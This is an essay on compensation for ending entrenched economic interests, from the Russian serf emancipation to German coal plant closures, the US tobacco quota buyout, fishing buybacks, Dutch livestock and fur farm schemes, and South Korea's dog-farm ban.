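Provinces with many serfs might also have differed in other ways that began to matter around 1861. To account for this, researchers used the state's seizure of church estates, mostly in 1764. The state rarely gave this land to nobles afterward, so provinces that had once had many church serfs had fewer private serfs a century later, for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects in 1861. To isolate the effect of the land purchases, the researchers used the lords' indebtedness to predict how fast each province would complete them.

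According to *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century. Three-quarters of the gain came within ten years. People born into former serf families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimeters taller on average than they would have under serfdom. These estimates are sensitive to method. The 2017 draft put the height gain at 1.35 centimeters.

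In their draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that emancipation alone raised grain yields in an average province by 35 percent of their 1858 level, and that the land reform then lowered them by 15 percent. They attribute the rise to the end of the "ratchet effect." Under serfdom, peasants had a reason to hold back because those who produced more risked having their dues raised the next year. The 1861 law fixed the dues. The gains appeared only in provinces where lords had not already committed themselves to stable dues, which supports this explanation.

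They blame the loss on communes that redistributed land, because a family had little reason to improve a strip it might have to give up. They found no significant loss where families kept their strips permanently. Redemption payments should have done less harm to incentives, since a household that grew more grain owed no more to the state. However, communes with permanent strips were concentrated in the western provinces, where peasants also paid a fair price. Some of the difference between the two kinds of commune may therefore come from lighter payments, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of payments from that of redistribution.

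The estimate that the land reform lowered yields by 15 percent also depends on lords' debts being unrelated to their provinces' farming prospects. In support of this assumption, a government committee concluded in 1856 that the amount lent in a province did not depend on its economic outlook. The simpler comparison, without the prediction from debts, found a negative effect too small to distinguish from chance.

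### Arrears and cancellation

According to the State Bank's accounts, former serfs made 988.9 million rubles in redemption payments from 1862 to 1891, or 96 percent of the amount due, although the figures before 1885 are less reliable. The high rate does not mean that they could afford the payments, because officials could seize and sell the property of those who fell behind, and joint liability made solvent households cover the debts of poor ones.

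The government reduced the payments when it made the remaining buyouts compulsory. From 1883 peasants in most of Russia paid a ruble less per allotment each year, which would have cut the 8 rubles in the example to 7. Arrears grew after the famine of 1891–92, and by the end of the century several central and eastern provinces owed more than a full year's payments. The government repeatedly postponed these debts and ended joint liability in most provinces in 1903.

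During the revolution of 1905, the tsar halved the payments for 1906 and canceled them from 1 January 1907. Peasants whose lords had delayed redemption longest benefited most. A commune that started paying in 1863 would have finished in 1911, so it was spared only the last five years of payments and half of the 1906 payment. One that started in 1883 would have paid until 1931, so it was spared about half of its payments.

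### What the payments bought from the nobility

Russia's lords did not revolt over abolition, and its terms gave different groups of them what they most wanted. In the north, where serfs' wages had been worth more than the soil, lords received a price well above the market value of the land. In the black-earth provinces, where the land was the main asset, they kept more of it. According to Dennison's (2013) review of his history of the reform, Igor Khristoforov sees the legislation as a half-baked compromise among reformers with different ideologies and little money.

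It is hard to know how much compensation the lords needed to accept emancipation. The tsar could legislate without them, and most of them depended on state credit. The Manifesto says that the nobility gave up its serfs voluntarily, but according to Софроненко the government prompted the Lithuanian nobles' petition that opened the public debate. The lords also had reason to fear that peasants would free themselves if the state did nothing. In 1862 nobles in Tver province asked for immediate compulsory buyouts, which suggests that some of them preferred state securities to years of collecting dues from resentful peasants.

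The peasants had no vote on the terms. By Lositsky's figures, they paid about 219 million rubles more than the land was worth at 1863–72 prices, or about 20 rubles per male serf, before interest. Many believed that the tsar had given them the land for free and that lords and officials were hiding the real law. Peasants protested on more than a thousand estates in 1861. In the village of Bezdna in Kazan province, a crowd gathered around a peasant who claimed to have found freedom on these terms in the statutes. Troops fired on the crowd that April and killed more than fifty people.

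## Paying coal companies to close

Since 2020, Germany has agreed to pay power companies for closing coal-fired plants early. Like the slave owners of the nineteenth century, the companies lose a profitable asset to a change in the law. But a coal plant eventually closes when it wears out or stops making money, so the owner loses only the profits the plant would have earned between the legal closing date and then. If a plant earns €10 million a year and a law closes it in 2028 instead of 2031, the owner loses at most €30 million. If the plant was going to close in 2028 anyway, the owner loses nothing, and any payment is a windfall.

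Coal produced about a third of Germany's electricity in 2018 and nearly 80 percent of the power sector's emissions, according to *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022). That year the government asked 31 representatives of industry, unions, environmental groups and coal regions to negotiate an exit. It wanted to avoid a repeat of the nuclear phase-out, which had led to lawsuits and settlements of more than €2.4 billion. The group proposed ending coal power by 2038, and parliament made that deadline law in July 2020.

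### The lignite settlement

Lignite is a low-grade coal that costs too much to transport far, so companies burn it next to the mine. Two companies, RWE in the west and LEAG in the east, controlled 90 percent of Germany's lignite capacity. With so few sellers, an auction would have had little competition, so the government negotiated. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, a total of €4.35 billion. Scott and colleagues report criticism that the government published no formula for these sums.

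Under European Union law, subsidies of this kind need the European Commission's approval. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2021, partly because Germany's estimate of lost profits extended to 2061 and assumed that some plants would run for up to 70 years. In December 2022 Germany submitted a new estimate for RWE. It covered only the nine units due to close by March 2025, counted profits only until the end of 2026, and used market prices for future delivery of electricity and emission permits.

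On this estimate, eight of the nine units would lose profits with a present value of €2.2 billion. The €2.6 billion for RWE, paid in installments through 2029, had a present value of €1.7 billion. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), the European Commission excluded the profits claimed for 2026, but the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the payment's present value. The Commission approved the aid in December 2023. RWE had estimated its losses at €8.7 billion, including €3.2 billion of additional costs.

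As in Britain in 1833, the German government settled on a sum before it had the valuation that eventually justified it. Electricity sold for an average of €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020, when parliament wrote the €2.6 billion in compensation into law. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, the average for 2022 was €235.40. Much of the profit in the new estimate therefore probably came from price rises that nobody foresaw at the time of the deal. The first unit to close, in December 2020, had no lost profits even by Germany's own calculation.

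The European Commission also concluded that German law would not have entitled RWE to compensation if the government had simply ordered the closures. An order to stop burning lignite would leave RWE its land and buildings, so it would restrict the use of property without expropriating it. German courts require payment for such restrictions only in cases of exceptional hardship. In 2009 the constitutional court had rejected a similar claim from an egg producer whose cages no longer met welfare rules, holding that the law need not stay unchanged long enough for investors to recover their costs. RWE would also have written off 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed, and the other two would have a book value of about €570 million in 2030. The nuclear companies had a stronger claim because an earlier law had promised them specific amounts of future output.

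These findings use different baselines. Without a closure law, RWE would probably have kept the plants running and earned more than the payment, but it would probably have received nothing under a law that ordered closure without compensation. Germany was therefore paying for a fixed timetable and for RWE's consent, which included a waiver of its right to sue.

In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no additional money. In return, the government let two older units run 15 months longer. RWE gave up eight years of output from about 3,000 megawatts, which suggests that it expected little profit from lignite in the 2030s, when emission permits would cost more.

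The European Commission approved LEAG's payment later, on terms that deal better with this uncertainty. LEAG first receives compensation for fixed costs, such as payments to workers and the extra cost of restoring the mines. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that a formula will then set the compensation for lost profits when each plant closes. The last plants close in 2038. If lignite is no longer profitable by then, LEAG should receive little for them, so the €1.75 billion is a maximum.

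Parliament also promised the coal regions about €40 billion by 2038, roughly nine times what it promised the two lignite companies. This money pays for railways, broadband, research institutes and support for workers who retire early. It does not depend on how profitable any plant would have been.

### Auctions for hard coal

Hard coal plants had many owners and could import their fuel, so Germany held auctions for them and for small lignite plants. Each owner submitted a sealed bid stating how many euros per megawatt of capacity it would accept to stop burning coal, and winners received what they had bid. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, explain that owners negotiating with the government have an incentive to exaggerate their plants' prospects, which they know better than the government does. A competitive auction discourages this because an owner who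 bids too high may lose and have to close later without compensation.

The law gave owners three reasons to bid early. The maximum bid fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last. From 2027 the government would order plants to close without payment, starting with the oldest. If a round attracted too few bids, the regulator would make up the shortfall by ordering the oldest plants to close without payment.

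| Round | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity awarded (MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2020 | 4,000 | about 4,800 | 6,047 to 150,000; average 66,259 |
| Second, April 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | all well below the maximum |
| Third, July 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000; average 102,799 |
| Seventh, August 2023 | 542 | about 280 | 45,000 to 85,200 |
| All seven | 10,900 | about 10,700 | |

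The average price rose by more than half between the first and third rounds, even though the maximum allowed bid fell, because the third round had too few bidders to keep prices down. The first-round figures come from Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*, and the others from the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

In the last round, bids fell about 262 megawatts short, so the regulator ordered the utility EnBW to close a plant of nearly 780 megawatts, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). At the highest winning bid, EnBW would have received about €66 million for a plant of that size. In all, 41 plants won payments and three had to close without any.

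The first five rounds cost about €700 million for roughly 10,000 megawatts, or €70,000 per megawatt. RWE's settlement was about €295,000 per megawatt, four times as much. The figures are not fully comparable, because lignite plants cost less to run and RWE also lost the use of its mines. Still, the bidders faced a real threat of unpaid closure, whereas RWE had a fixed sum written into law.

A low price can also mean that a plant had little future. In the first round, winners had to stop selling power only a month after the award, which Srivastav and Zaehringer say raised concerns that the money went to plants already due to close. In the third round, at least one owner asked for no payment. Scott and colleagues warn that the prospect of payment may also have kept some loss-making plants open longer. Some of the public money may have paid for closures that the auctions had delayed.

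Other winners were modern plants that could have run for decades, such as Vattenfall's two 800-megawatt units at Moorburg in Hamburg, which opened in 2015. The ranking rule favored them because the regulator divided each bid by the plant's past yearly emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first. Suppose that for each megawatt, a modern plant emits 5,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year and bids €100,000, while an old one that seldom runs emits 2,000 tons and bids €60,000. The modern plant wins at €20 per ton against €30, although it burns less coal for each unit of electricity. Modern plants made up about two-thirds of the winning capacity in the first round.

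The energy crisis gave owners a reason to keep their plants. A plant running 4,000 hours a year at a margin of €50 per megawatt-hour would earn €200,000 per megawatt, more than the highest bid the law had allowed. Three of the four rounds before 2023 attracted too few bids. The government also let plants return to the market temporarily, and by January 2023 owners had declared the return of 12 units, or 40 percent of the capacity it had paid to close (Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*). This suggests that many of these plants would have kept running through the crisis without the auctions.

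The Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) summarizes a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen, who estimate that the closures could avoid about 300 million tons of carbon dioxide. At about €700 million, that would be a little over €2 a ton, compared with an average of €81 for an EU permit to emit a ton in 2022. The closures are good value only if most of these plants would otherwise have run for years. The EU also caps total emissions, so a plant that closes leaves permits for someone else to use. Germany promised to cancel a matching number of permits. Without that cancellation, the auctions would mostly have moved emissions elsewhere.

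Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest letting owners submit separate bids for several closing dates, which would help show which plants were going to close anyway. An owner who wants €100,000 per megawatt to close in 2022 but would close in 2026 for free is revealing roughly when the plant stops being worth running.

### The Netherlands, Britain and Alberta

In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law banning coal in power stations. The law gave the newest plants, which had opened a few years earlier, until 2030 and offered their owners no general compensation. RWE and Uniper sued in the Dutch courts and also brought international arbitration claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague rejected the companies' claims. It found that they could have foreseen measures against coal when they built the plants and that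 the transition period gave them time to adapt. The arbitration cases ended without an award.

The Dutch government did pay when it wanted a faster exit. It gave Vattenfall €52.5 million to close its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years before the ban would have applied. The payment came to about €80,000 per megawatt, close to the German auction prices, and covered a defined period of five years. In 2021 the government offered up to €212.5 million to close a plant in Rotterdam early, but the owner withdrew the next year when electricity prices rose sharply.

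Britain made coal power unprofitable without paying owners to close their plants. In 2013 it began taxing power station fuel according to its carbon content, on top of the price of EU permits. The tax reached £18 per ton of carbon dioxide in the mid-2010s. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to its costs, compared with about £7 for a modern gas plant. EU pollution rules closed several older coal plants by the end of 2015. The government announced an end date for coal power that year, after much of the decline was under way. Coal's share of electricity fell from about 40 percent in 2012 to under 2 percent in 2020, and the last plant closed on 30 September 2024. Consumers paid part of the cost through higher electricity prices, and some coal plants received payments for staying available in winter.

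Alberta, which decided in 2015 to stop burning coal by 2030, tried to pay only for early closure. Canadian federal rules already required 12 of the province's 18 coal units to close by 2030, so Alberta paid nothing for those. For the other six, it promised three companies C$97 million a year for 14 years, or about C$1.36 billion. The sum depended on each unit's book value and the share of its remaining life that fell after 2030. For a unit with 45 years left, 30 of them after 2030, the province would pay two-thirds of the book value.

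This formula assumed that the units would otherwise have burned coal for as long as the rules allowed. Cheap gas and a rising carbon price made that unlikely, and the province's last coal unit switched fuels in 2024, six years before the deadline. So Alberta probably paid for some years in which the plants would not have burned coal anyway.

### Buying deposits and leaving them in the ground

When some countries burn less coal, the world price falls, and other countries buy more. If they mine less instead, the price rises and mines elsewhere expand. Economists call both effects leakage. In *Buy coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad proposed that countries willing to act on climate change should buy coal deposits in other countries and leave them unused.

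The coalition would need to buy only the foreign deposits that its own cuts would make profitable to mine. Suppose coal sells for $100 a ton, and the coalition wants to cut its own mining, which would push the price to $110. Foreign deposits that cost between $100 and $110 a ton to mine would become profitable and replace much of the lost output. A deposit that costs $105 a ton to mine earns nothing at the old price and $5 a ton at the new one, so its owner should sell the mining rights cheaply, even though its coal does as much damage as any other. Once the coalition has bought these deposits, it can cut its own mining without mines elsewhere expanding. Consumption elsewhere wouldn't rise either, because the higher price would lead consumers everywhere to use less coal.

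Buyers have to choose deposits that would otherwise be mined, and sellers have to keep them closed permanently. A later government could keep the money and reopen the mine. Owners also have a reason to hold out, because their deposits may become more valuable as others sell. The scheme would offer little benefit for lignite, which is rarely traded across borders.

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave a large oil field under Yasuní National Park undeveloped if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. It had received only about $13 million when it abandoned the plan in 2013. Unlike the deposits Harstad had in mind, the field was well worth drilling, so the price was high.

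### Early retirement in Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa

Many coal plants in Asia sell their power under decades-long contracts that pay them for being available even when nobody needs their electricity. Cheaper renewable energy does not drive these plants out of business, so paying to end the contracts can bring closure forward by many years.

One way to pay for closing a coal plant early is to refinance it. If a contract yields $50 million a year for 20 more years and the owner expects a 12 percent return, the contract is worth about $373 million to the owner. A buyer who can borrow at 6 percent could pay that price, repay the loan from the same $50 million a year in a little over ten years, and then close the plant. The lower interest rate makes it possible to close the plant almost ten years early, although the utility still has to replace the electricity.

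In 2021 the Asian Development Bank began promoting deals that pay owners to close coal plants early. Its first major project was Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt plant in Indonesia, whose owners provisionally agreed in 2023 to end its contract in 2035 instead of 2042. In December 2025 the Indonesian government dropped the plan. It said the plant was relatively efficient and had many years left, and that it would look for an older one. An older plant would cost less to buy out but would also be closer to shutting down anyway.

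In the Philippines, the energy company ACEN sold a 246-megawatt plant in 2022 to investors who agreed to close it by 2040, about 15 years early. ACEN has also explored closing it as early as 2030 by selling carbon credits for the emissions avoided.

In South Africa, the state utility Eskom closed its Komati plant in October 2022, and the World Bank approved $497 million to dismantle it, build renewable capacity on the site and support the local economy. Komati was about 60 years old and only one of its nine units was still running, so it was due to close anyway, and the money paid for what came afterward. Amid severe power shortages, Eskom then postponed closing three other old plants until 2030. In March 2025 the United States withdrew from the international partnerships meant to finance the move away from coal in South Africa and Indonesia.

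## Buying out tobacco quotas, fishing boats and livestock farms

In October 2004 the U.S. Congress promised tobacco farmers and landowners about $9.6 billion to end a system of quotas. Afterward anyone could grow as much tobacco as they liked, and the recipients did not have to close anything, unlike the German coal companies. Governments that pay people to stop fishing or raising animals have a harder task, because newcomers can replace the boats and farms that were bought out.

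### The tobacco quota buyout

From the late 1930s, farmers in most American tobacco regions could sell their crop only under a quota, which was the right to sell a set number of pounds a year at a price the government supported. The Department of Agriculture estimated demand each year, set a national total low enough to keep the price up, and divided it among quota owners by historical share. Owners could rent out their quotas, and retired farmers usually did. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2010), in *Post-buyout Structural Change in the Peanut and Tobacco Sectors*, count more than 350,000 quota owners in 2004 but about 57,000 tobacco farms. Rented quota accounted for about 60 percent of the crop.

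Price supports made American tobacco expensive, so buyers turned to foreign growers and the government kept cutting the quotas. Will Snell, an agricultural economist, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that people had spent 10 to 15 years trying to patch the program before Congress bought it out.

According to Womach's *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (2005), quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and growers received $3, both in ten equal yearly installments. Growers lost a third of their payment for each year from 2002 to 2004 in which they had not grown tobacco. On a farm with a quota of 10,000 pounds, the owner collected $70,000 and the grower $30,000, and a farmer who both owned the quota and grew the tobacco collected $100,000. At 6 percent interest, the owner's ten yearly payments of 70 cents per pound had a present value of about $5.15. Anyone who wanted the money sooner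 could sign the payments over to a bank for a smaller lump sum.

Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout through a levy based on their market shares, which came to about 5 cents on a pack of cigarettes. Congress capped total spending at $10.14 billion, including losses on tobacco left over from the old program. It also ended about $2.6 billion in payments that manufacturers still owed the tobacco-growing states under an earlier agreement, which reduced the net cost of the buyout payments to manufacturers to about $7 billion. Manufacturers also gained from a fall of about 20 percent in leaf prices.

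Some public health groups had backed the buyout because they hoped the same law would let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The final bill left out that power, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

The number of farms growing the two main types of tobacco fell by nearly 60 percent in a year, and from about 50,000 in 2004 to 15,500 in 2007. But the remaining farms were larger, and together they grew about as much tobacco as before. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Shrinking Role of Tobacco Farming and Tobacco Product Manufacturing* (2026) puts the American crop at 803 million pounds in 2003 and 801 million in 2008. Dohlman and colleagues report that growers who stayed in business spent about 40 percent of their buyout payments on land or equipment for tobacco, which helped keep production up.

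By 2022 only 2,987 American farms grew tobacco, and the 2023 crop was 432 million pounds. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids holds that the buyout sharply accelerated the industry's decline, which is true of the number of farms, but the group's own figures show no fall in output in the first few years. The later fall is more simply explained by cigarette sales, which dropped by a third between 2013 and 2023.

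### The New England fishing buyback

Governments buy back fishing boats and licenses when a fleet has grown too large for the fish. Between 1995 and 1998, the US government spent $24.4 million on 79 boats that caught cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish off New England, along with all their federal permits. That was about $309,000 a boat. In 1996 these boats landed about 15 million pounds, or 19 percent of the catch, so the government paid about $1.63 for each pound of yearly catch it removed.

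GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how other boats then replaced some of the catch that the government had paid to remove. The government had bought fewer than 5 percent of the 1,763 permits for the fishery. Holders of another 691 permits had caught nothing in 1996 and could start fishing at any time. By 1998, 62 previously inactive boats were landing 1.5 million pounds a year. Eight sellers had bought other boats and increased those boats' catch by 0.7 million pounds. Together, the two groups replaced about 15 percent of the removed catch, which raised the government's price to about $1.91 per pound removed.

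The eventual price could be much higher. The 62 boats had more than two-thirds of the fishing capacity of the 79 that the government had bought, judged by length, tonnage and engine power. If they came to use all of that capacity, and catches rose in proportion, the program would have removed about 5 million pounds of yearly catch at nearly $5 a pound.

The auditors interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers in early 2000. Twenty-six were still fishing for the same species, and nine mainly caught lobster, which was also overfished. Only six had retired. Much of the money had gone to people who had not left the industry. The Department of Commerce replied that the program was partly disaster relief for fishing communities, and by that standard it mattered less whether the sellers returned to fishing.

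In 1998 Congress paid $90.2 million to buy out 9 of the 30 factory trawlers fishing for Alaskan pollock in the Bering Sea, $75 million of it as a loan that the remaining fishermen had to repay. The owners had to scrap eight of the trawlers, and the ninth could never again fish in US waters. Congress also barred new factory trawlers, except as replacements. The owners of the other 21 formed a cooperative that gave each member a fixed share of the catch. Members no longer had to race each other for fish, so they voluntarily stopped using four more boats.

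Washington State bought more than 800 salmon permits between 1995 and 1998. Fishing there did not recover, but auditors attributed this to a collapse in salmon numbers and prices rather than to the program's rules. But 229 of the sellers were still fishing in Oregon and Alaska. In Alaska they caught less salmon than before but more than tripled their catch of other fish.

### When owners expect a buyback

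The usual criticism of fishing buybacks is that boats return to the fishery afterward. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) argue in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* that owners who expect a buyback will also invest too much in boats beforehand.

Suppose a boat costs $1 million and will be worth $100,000 as scrap in five years, when the fishery is overcrowded. At 6 percent interest, the scrap is worth about $75,000 today, so an owner will build the boat only if the expected fishing profits are worth at least $925,000. If the owner is sure that the government will buy the boat for $400,000 instead, that payment is worth about $299,000 today, and profits of $701,000 are enough. Owners therefore build boats that would otherwise have lost money. These boats compete for the same fish, and the government buys from a larger fleet than if nobody had expected a buyout.

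Economists call this a time consistency problem. The government would do best to promise never to buy boats, but once the fleet is too large, buying some of them looks like the best remedy. Owners expect this, so they do not believe the promise. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude that individual transferable quotas, which give each owner a share of the total catch that they can sell, cannot be relied on to remove the problem fully.

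The argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how confidently owners expect to be paid. The New England figures show that boats returned after a buyback, but they don't show that owners overbuilt in advance. Norway provides some slight evidence that expectations matter, because boat owners there dropped a plan to finance their own buyback after learning that the government was prepared to help.

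### Livestock farms in the Netherlands

Payments to close animal farms are the nearest modern parallel to buying out slave owners, because pigs, mink and dogs, unlike boats, can almost certainly suffer. But emancipation freed people who were already alive, whereas animals on a farm that closes usually go to slaughter as planned. The benefit is that the farmer breeds no more of them.

The Dutch government bought out livestock farms to reduce nitrogen pollution, not for the animals' sake. Manure releases ammonia, which deposits nitrogen on protected nature areas, and court rulings had made it hard to license anything that added more. In 2023 the government opened two voluntary schemes, Lbv and Lbv-plus, the second for farms that caused the most damage. The European Commission approved €1.47 billion for them. Farmers could receive up to 100 percent of their losses under Lbv and up to 120 percent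 under Lbv-plus, covering the value of their barns and production rights. In return they had to close the site permanently and promise not to raise the same animals elsewhere in the EU.

Dutch farmers need production rights to keep pigs, poultry or dairy cows, and a national limit on these rights keeps the number of animals down. When a farmer joined one of the schemes, the government canceled the rights instead of letting another farmer buy them. Veal farming has no such rights, so closing a veal farm does not lower a national limit. A 2025 scheme for veal calves, goats, ducks and rabbits still requires farms to close permanently, according to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2025).

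Applications for Lbv closed in December 2023 and for Lbv-plus in December 2024. Pig farmers submitted 555 applications, more than dairy farmers (394) or poultry farmers (220), according to Pig Business' *Varkenshouders blijven koplopers in aanvragen voor Lbv- en Lbv-plusregelingen*. Applications were not binding. By late August 2024 the government had sent out 629 decisions under Lbv, but farmers had signed and returned only 85 agreements. Under the more generous Lbv-plus, the government had sent out 692 decisions and farmers had signed 305 agreements.

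The offer became less attractive after two rulings by the country's highest administrative court on 18 December 2024. Farmers who closed had been allowed to keep 15 percent of their nature permit for another business on the site, but the rulings made this nearly impossible in practice. Christian Democrat members of parliament complained that many farms had withdrawn as a result, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. In January 2026, 960 grants were still in place under the two schemes.

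That month the government published a draft of another national scheme for voluntary closures, and the minister answered questions from members of parliament about it in February. Repeated offers give farmers a reason to wait for better terms, much like the boat owners in Clark and colleagues' work. But Dutch farmers cannot respond by adding pigs unless they buy production rights from someone else.

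As with the German coal plants, some of the money probably went to owners who were about to stop anyway. Tighter environmental rules had already forced many Dutch farmers to choose between buying expensive new equipment and quitting.

### Fur farms

Most European countries that banned fur farming gave farmers several years to close, but they differed on whether to pay them. The Netherlands passed a ban in 2013 that gave mink farmers until 2024 to close but no general compensation. The farmers sued. A lower court sided with them, but an appeal court ruled in 2015 that the long transition was enough, and the Supreme Court agreed the next year. When the coronavirus spread through mink farms in 2020, the government moved the deadline up to January 2021 and compensated farmers for the lost years. It also paid to speed up the Dutch coal phase-out, which it had likewise first ordered without compensation.

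Poland, Europe's largest fur producer, chose to pay farmers from the start. On 2 December 2025, President Karol Nawrocki signed a fur farming ban that barred new farms at once and gave existing ones until 31 December 2033 to close (Fur Free Alliance's *Poland bans fur farming* (2025)). A farmer who closes by 1 January 2027 can claim 25 percent of average yearly revenue from 2020 to 2024. The rate falls for later closures and reaches zero after five years. Workers receive a year's severance pay.

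This payment is small. A farm with average sales of 2 million zlotys a year would receive 500,000 for giving up seven more years of legal business. At 6 percent interest, seven years of profit are worth more than that if the farm earns more than about 90,000 zlotys a year, or 4.5 percent of its sales. Leaving aside the smaller payments for closing later, the offer should appeal mostly to farms that are barely profitable. There may be many of these, since the number of Polish fur farms fell from 810 in 2015 to 209 in 2024, before the ban, according to official statistics cited by The Portugal News (2025). Take-up will be clearer after the first deadline.

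A compensated shutdown can largely end an industry even when the law later lets it restart, as happened with mink farming in Denmark. In November 2020 the government ordered the killing of every mink in the country, up to 17 million animals, because it feared a mutated coronavirus. Parliament then set aside up to 18.8 billion kroner for farmers and their suppliers. Mink farming became legal again in 2023, but only a handful of farmers went back to it because the breeding stock was gone and pelt prices were low.

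### Dog farms in South Korea

South Korea's parliament voted in January 2024 to ban breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for meat, with criminal penalties from February 2027. The farmers' association had asked for 2 million won (about $1,500) a dog and ten years to adjust. The government gave them three years and between 225,000 and 600,000 won a dog, paying the most to farms that closed first. Farms that failed to file a closure plan would get nothing and might have to shut immediately, as Im and Lim report in *Korea to help dog meat restaurants get out of the business*.

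Because the payment per dog fell over time, a farmer with 300 dogs could collect 180 million won by closing in the first period but only 67.5 million by waiting until the last. The Korea Times (2024) predicted that farmers would reject the offer, but most accepted it.

| Date | Farms closed, of 1,537 |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,072 (70%) |
| December 2025 | 1,204 (78%) |
| May 2026 | more than 80% |

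In figures from 2025, 172 farms, or 34 percent of those that had planned to close in the final period, had already closed (Asia Business Daily's *One Year After the Dog Meat Consumption Ban Act*). An official at the agriculture ministry attributed this to early-closure payments and seasonal demand.

Farmers accepted less than a third of what they had asked for because refusing would not have saved their business. Lincoln's 1862 offer to the border states came with no such deadline, and their congressmen turned it down. Demand was also shrinking. At a market near Seoul that was once a center of the trade, Shim and Kim (2026) found in August that many restaurants had switched to black goat stew.

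The government paid farmers to close, regardless of what happened to their dogs. Shelters could take only a small fraction of the animals, so many farmers probably sold their dogs for meat. Paying per dog can also encourage farmers to breed more before the count, unless the government bases payments on numbers from before the announcement.

### What kept capacity from returning

The Bering Sea trawlers stayed out of the fishery because their sellers gave up both the boats and the right to fish, and no one else could take their place. Sellers in New England's buyback also gave up their boats and permanently surrendered their permits, but hundreds of unused permits remained, and sellers could return by buying another boat. A rule against re-entry therefore has to cover sellers, anyone who might replace them, and unused permits.

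A buyout's restrictions also have to cover more than the activity the government is paying to end. New England fishermen moved into lobster, and Washington fishermen moved to Alaska. The Dutch buyout bars farmers from raising the same animals anywhere in the EU, which is meant to keep them from relocating, but a former pig farmer could still raise another kind of animal.

The tobacco buyout also had an early cut-off date. Congress passed the law in 2004 but based payments on 2002 quotas, and the USDA paid nothing for quotas that farms first received in 2003 or 2004. A cut-off date has to come before owners start to expect a buyout, not just before the law passes. Repeated buybacks make that harder, because each one gives owners a reason to expect the next.

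None of these conditions reduces demand. South Koreans may still legally eat dog meat, although no one there may sell it, and Dutch pig farms can close without anyone in Europe eating less pork. If farmers abroad raise more pigs to replace the Dutch ones, nature areas in the Netherlands get cleaner but the total number of farmed animals hardly changes.

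## Whether paying owners speeds reform

Economists, lawyers and historians disagree about whether paying owners speeds reform. South Korea's dog farmers accepted a low offer and the American border states refused theirs, which suggests that payment works only when owners expect to do worse by refusing it.

### How payment can speed reform

Paying owners can remove their reason to fight reform. A 1980 article on deregulation in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, calls this disarming the opposition. Trebilcock's *The political economy of policy transitions* applies the idea to Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. He argues that many abolitionists accepted payment and apprenticeship as concessions needed to pass the bill, especially in the House of Lords, where plantation owners were strong. Kumarasingham's *The Price of Freedom* counts three dukes, a marquess,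 sixteen earls and more than a hundred members of Parliament among the recipients of compensation.

Trebilcock, a law professor in Toronto, thinks major reforms are feasible if leaders combine relief for those who lose out with arguments that appeal to voters' values. Besides paying cash, governments can phase a rule in or exempt existing owners from it (grandfathering). In a Policy Options excerpt from his 2014 book, he notes that even strong supporters of American gun control propose limits only on new purchases. Free-womb laws similarly let owners keep the people they already enslaved, which made the laws easier to pass.

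Payment can also divide owners. Many British owners lived in Britain and held enslaved people in the Caribbean as an investment, often after an inheritance or a borrower's default. By the 1820s these investments were hard to sell, because few people in Britain wanted Caribbean property and the government had almost stopped the trade in enslaved people between colonies. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) cites historians who think compensation appealed to such owners because it turned these investments into cash. The Marquis of Chandos, who chaired the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 people in Jamaica. Planters who lived on their estates needed workers for the next harvest and had less reason to prefer cash.

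Finally, payment answers a legal objection. British governments already paid for land they took by compulsory purchase, and slave owners demanded the same treatment. Leon-Ablan adds that the prospect of payment made Jamaica less likely to declare independence as a way to keep slavery.

### How payment can slow it

A reform can fail because the payment costs too much. In 1985 Senators Rudy Boschwitz and David Boren proposed replacing US farm price supports with payments that would shrink to zero over six years. *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2021) reports an official cost estimate of $51 billion for the first three years, an average of $17 billion a year. Republicans rejected the plan as too expensive. The existing program went on to cost $25.8 billion in a single year.

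A duty to pay can also protect owners who oppose reform. In 1857 proslavery delegates in Kansas drafted a state constitution that promised owners compensation if the state ever abolished slavery. According to Stohler's *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism*, they wanted to protect owners from future elected governments. The next year, antislavery delegates wrote a rival constitution without that guarantee.

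The economist James Buchanan argued that we can know a reform is an improvement only if everyone whose rights it changes agrees to it, which in practice means paying the losers until they consent. Meadowcroft (2023) argues in *Exchanges with and without the sword* that by this logic abolition required the slave owners' consent. Buchanan recognized that his rule favored existing arrangements.

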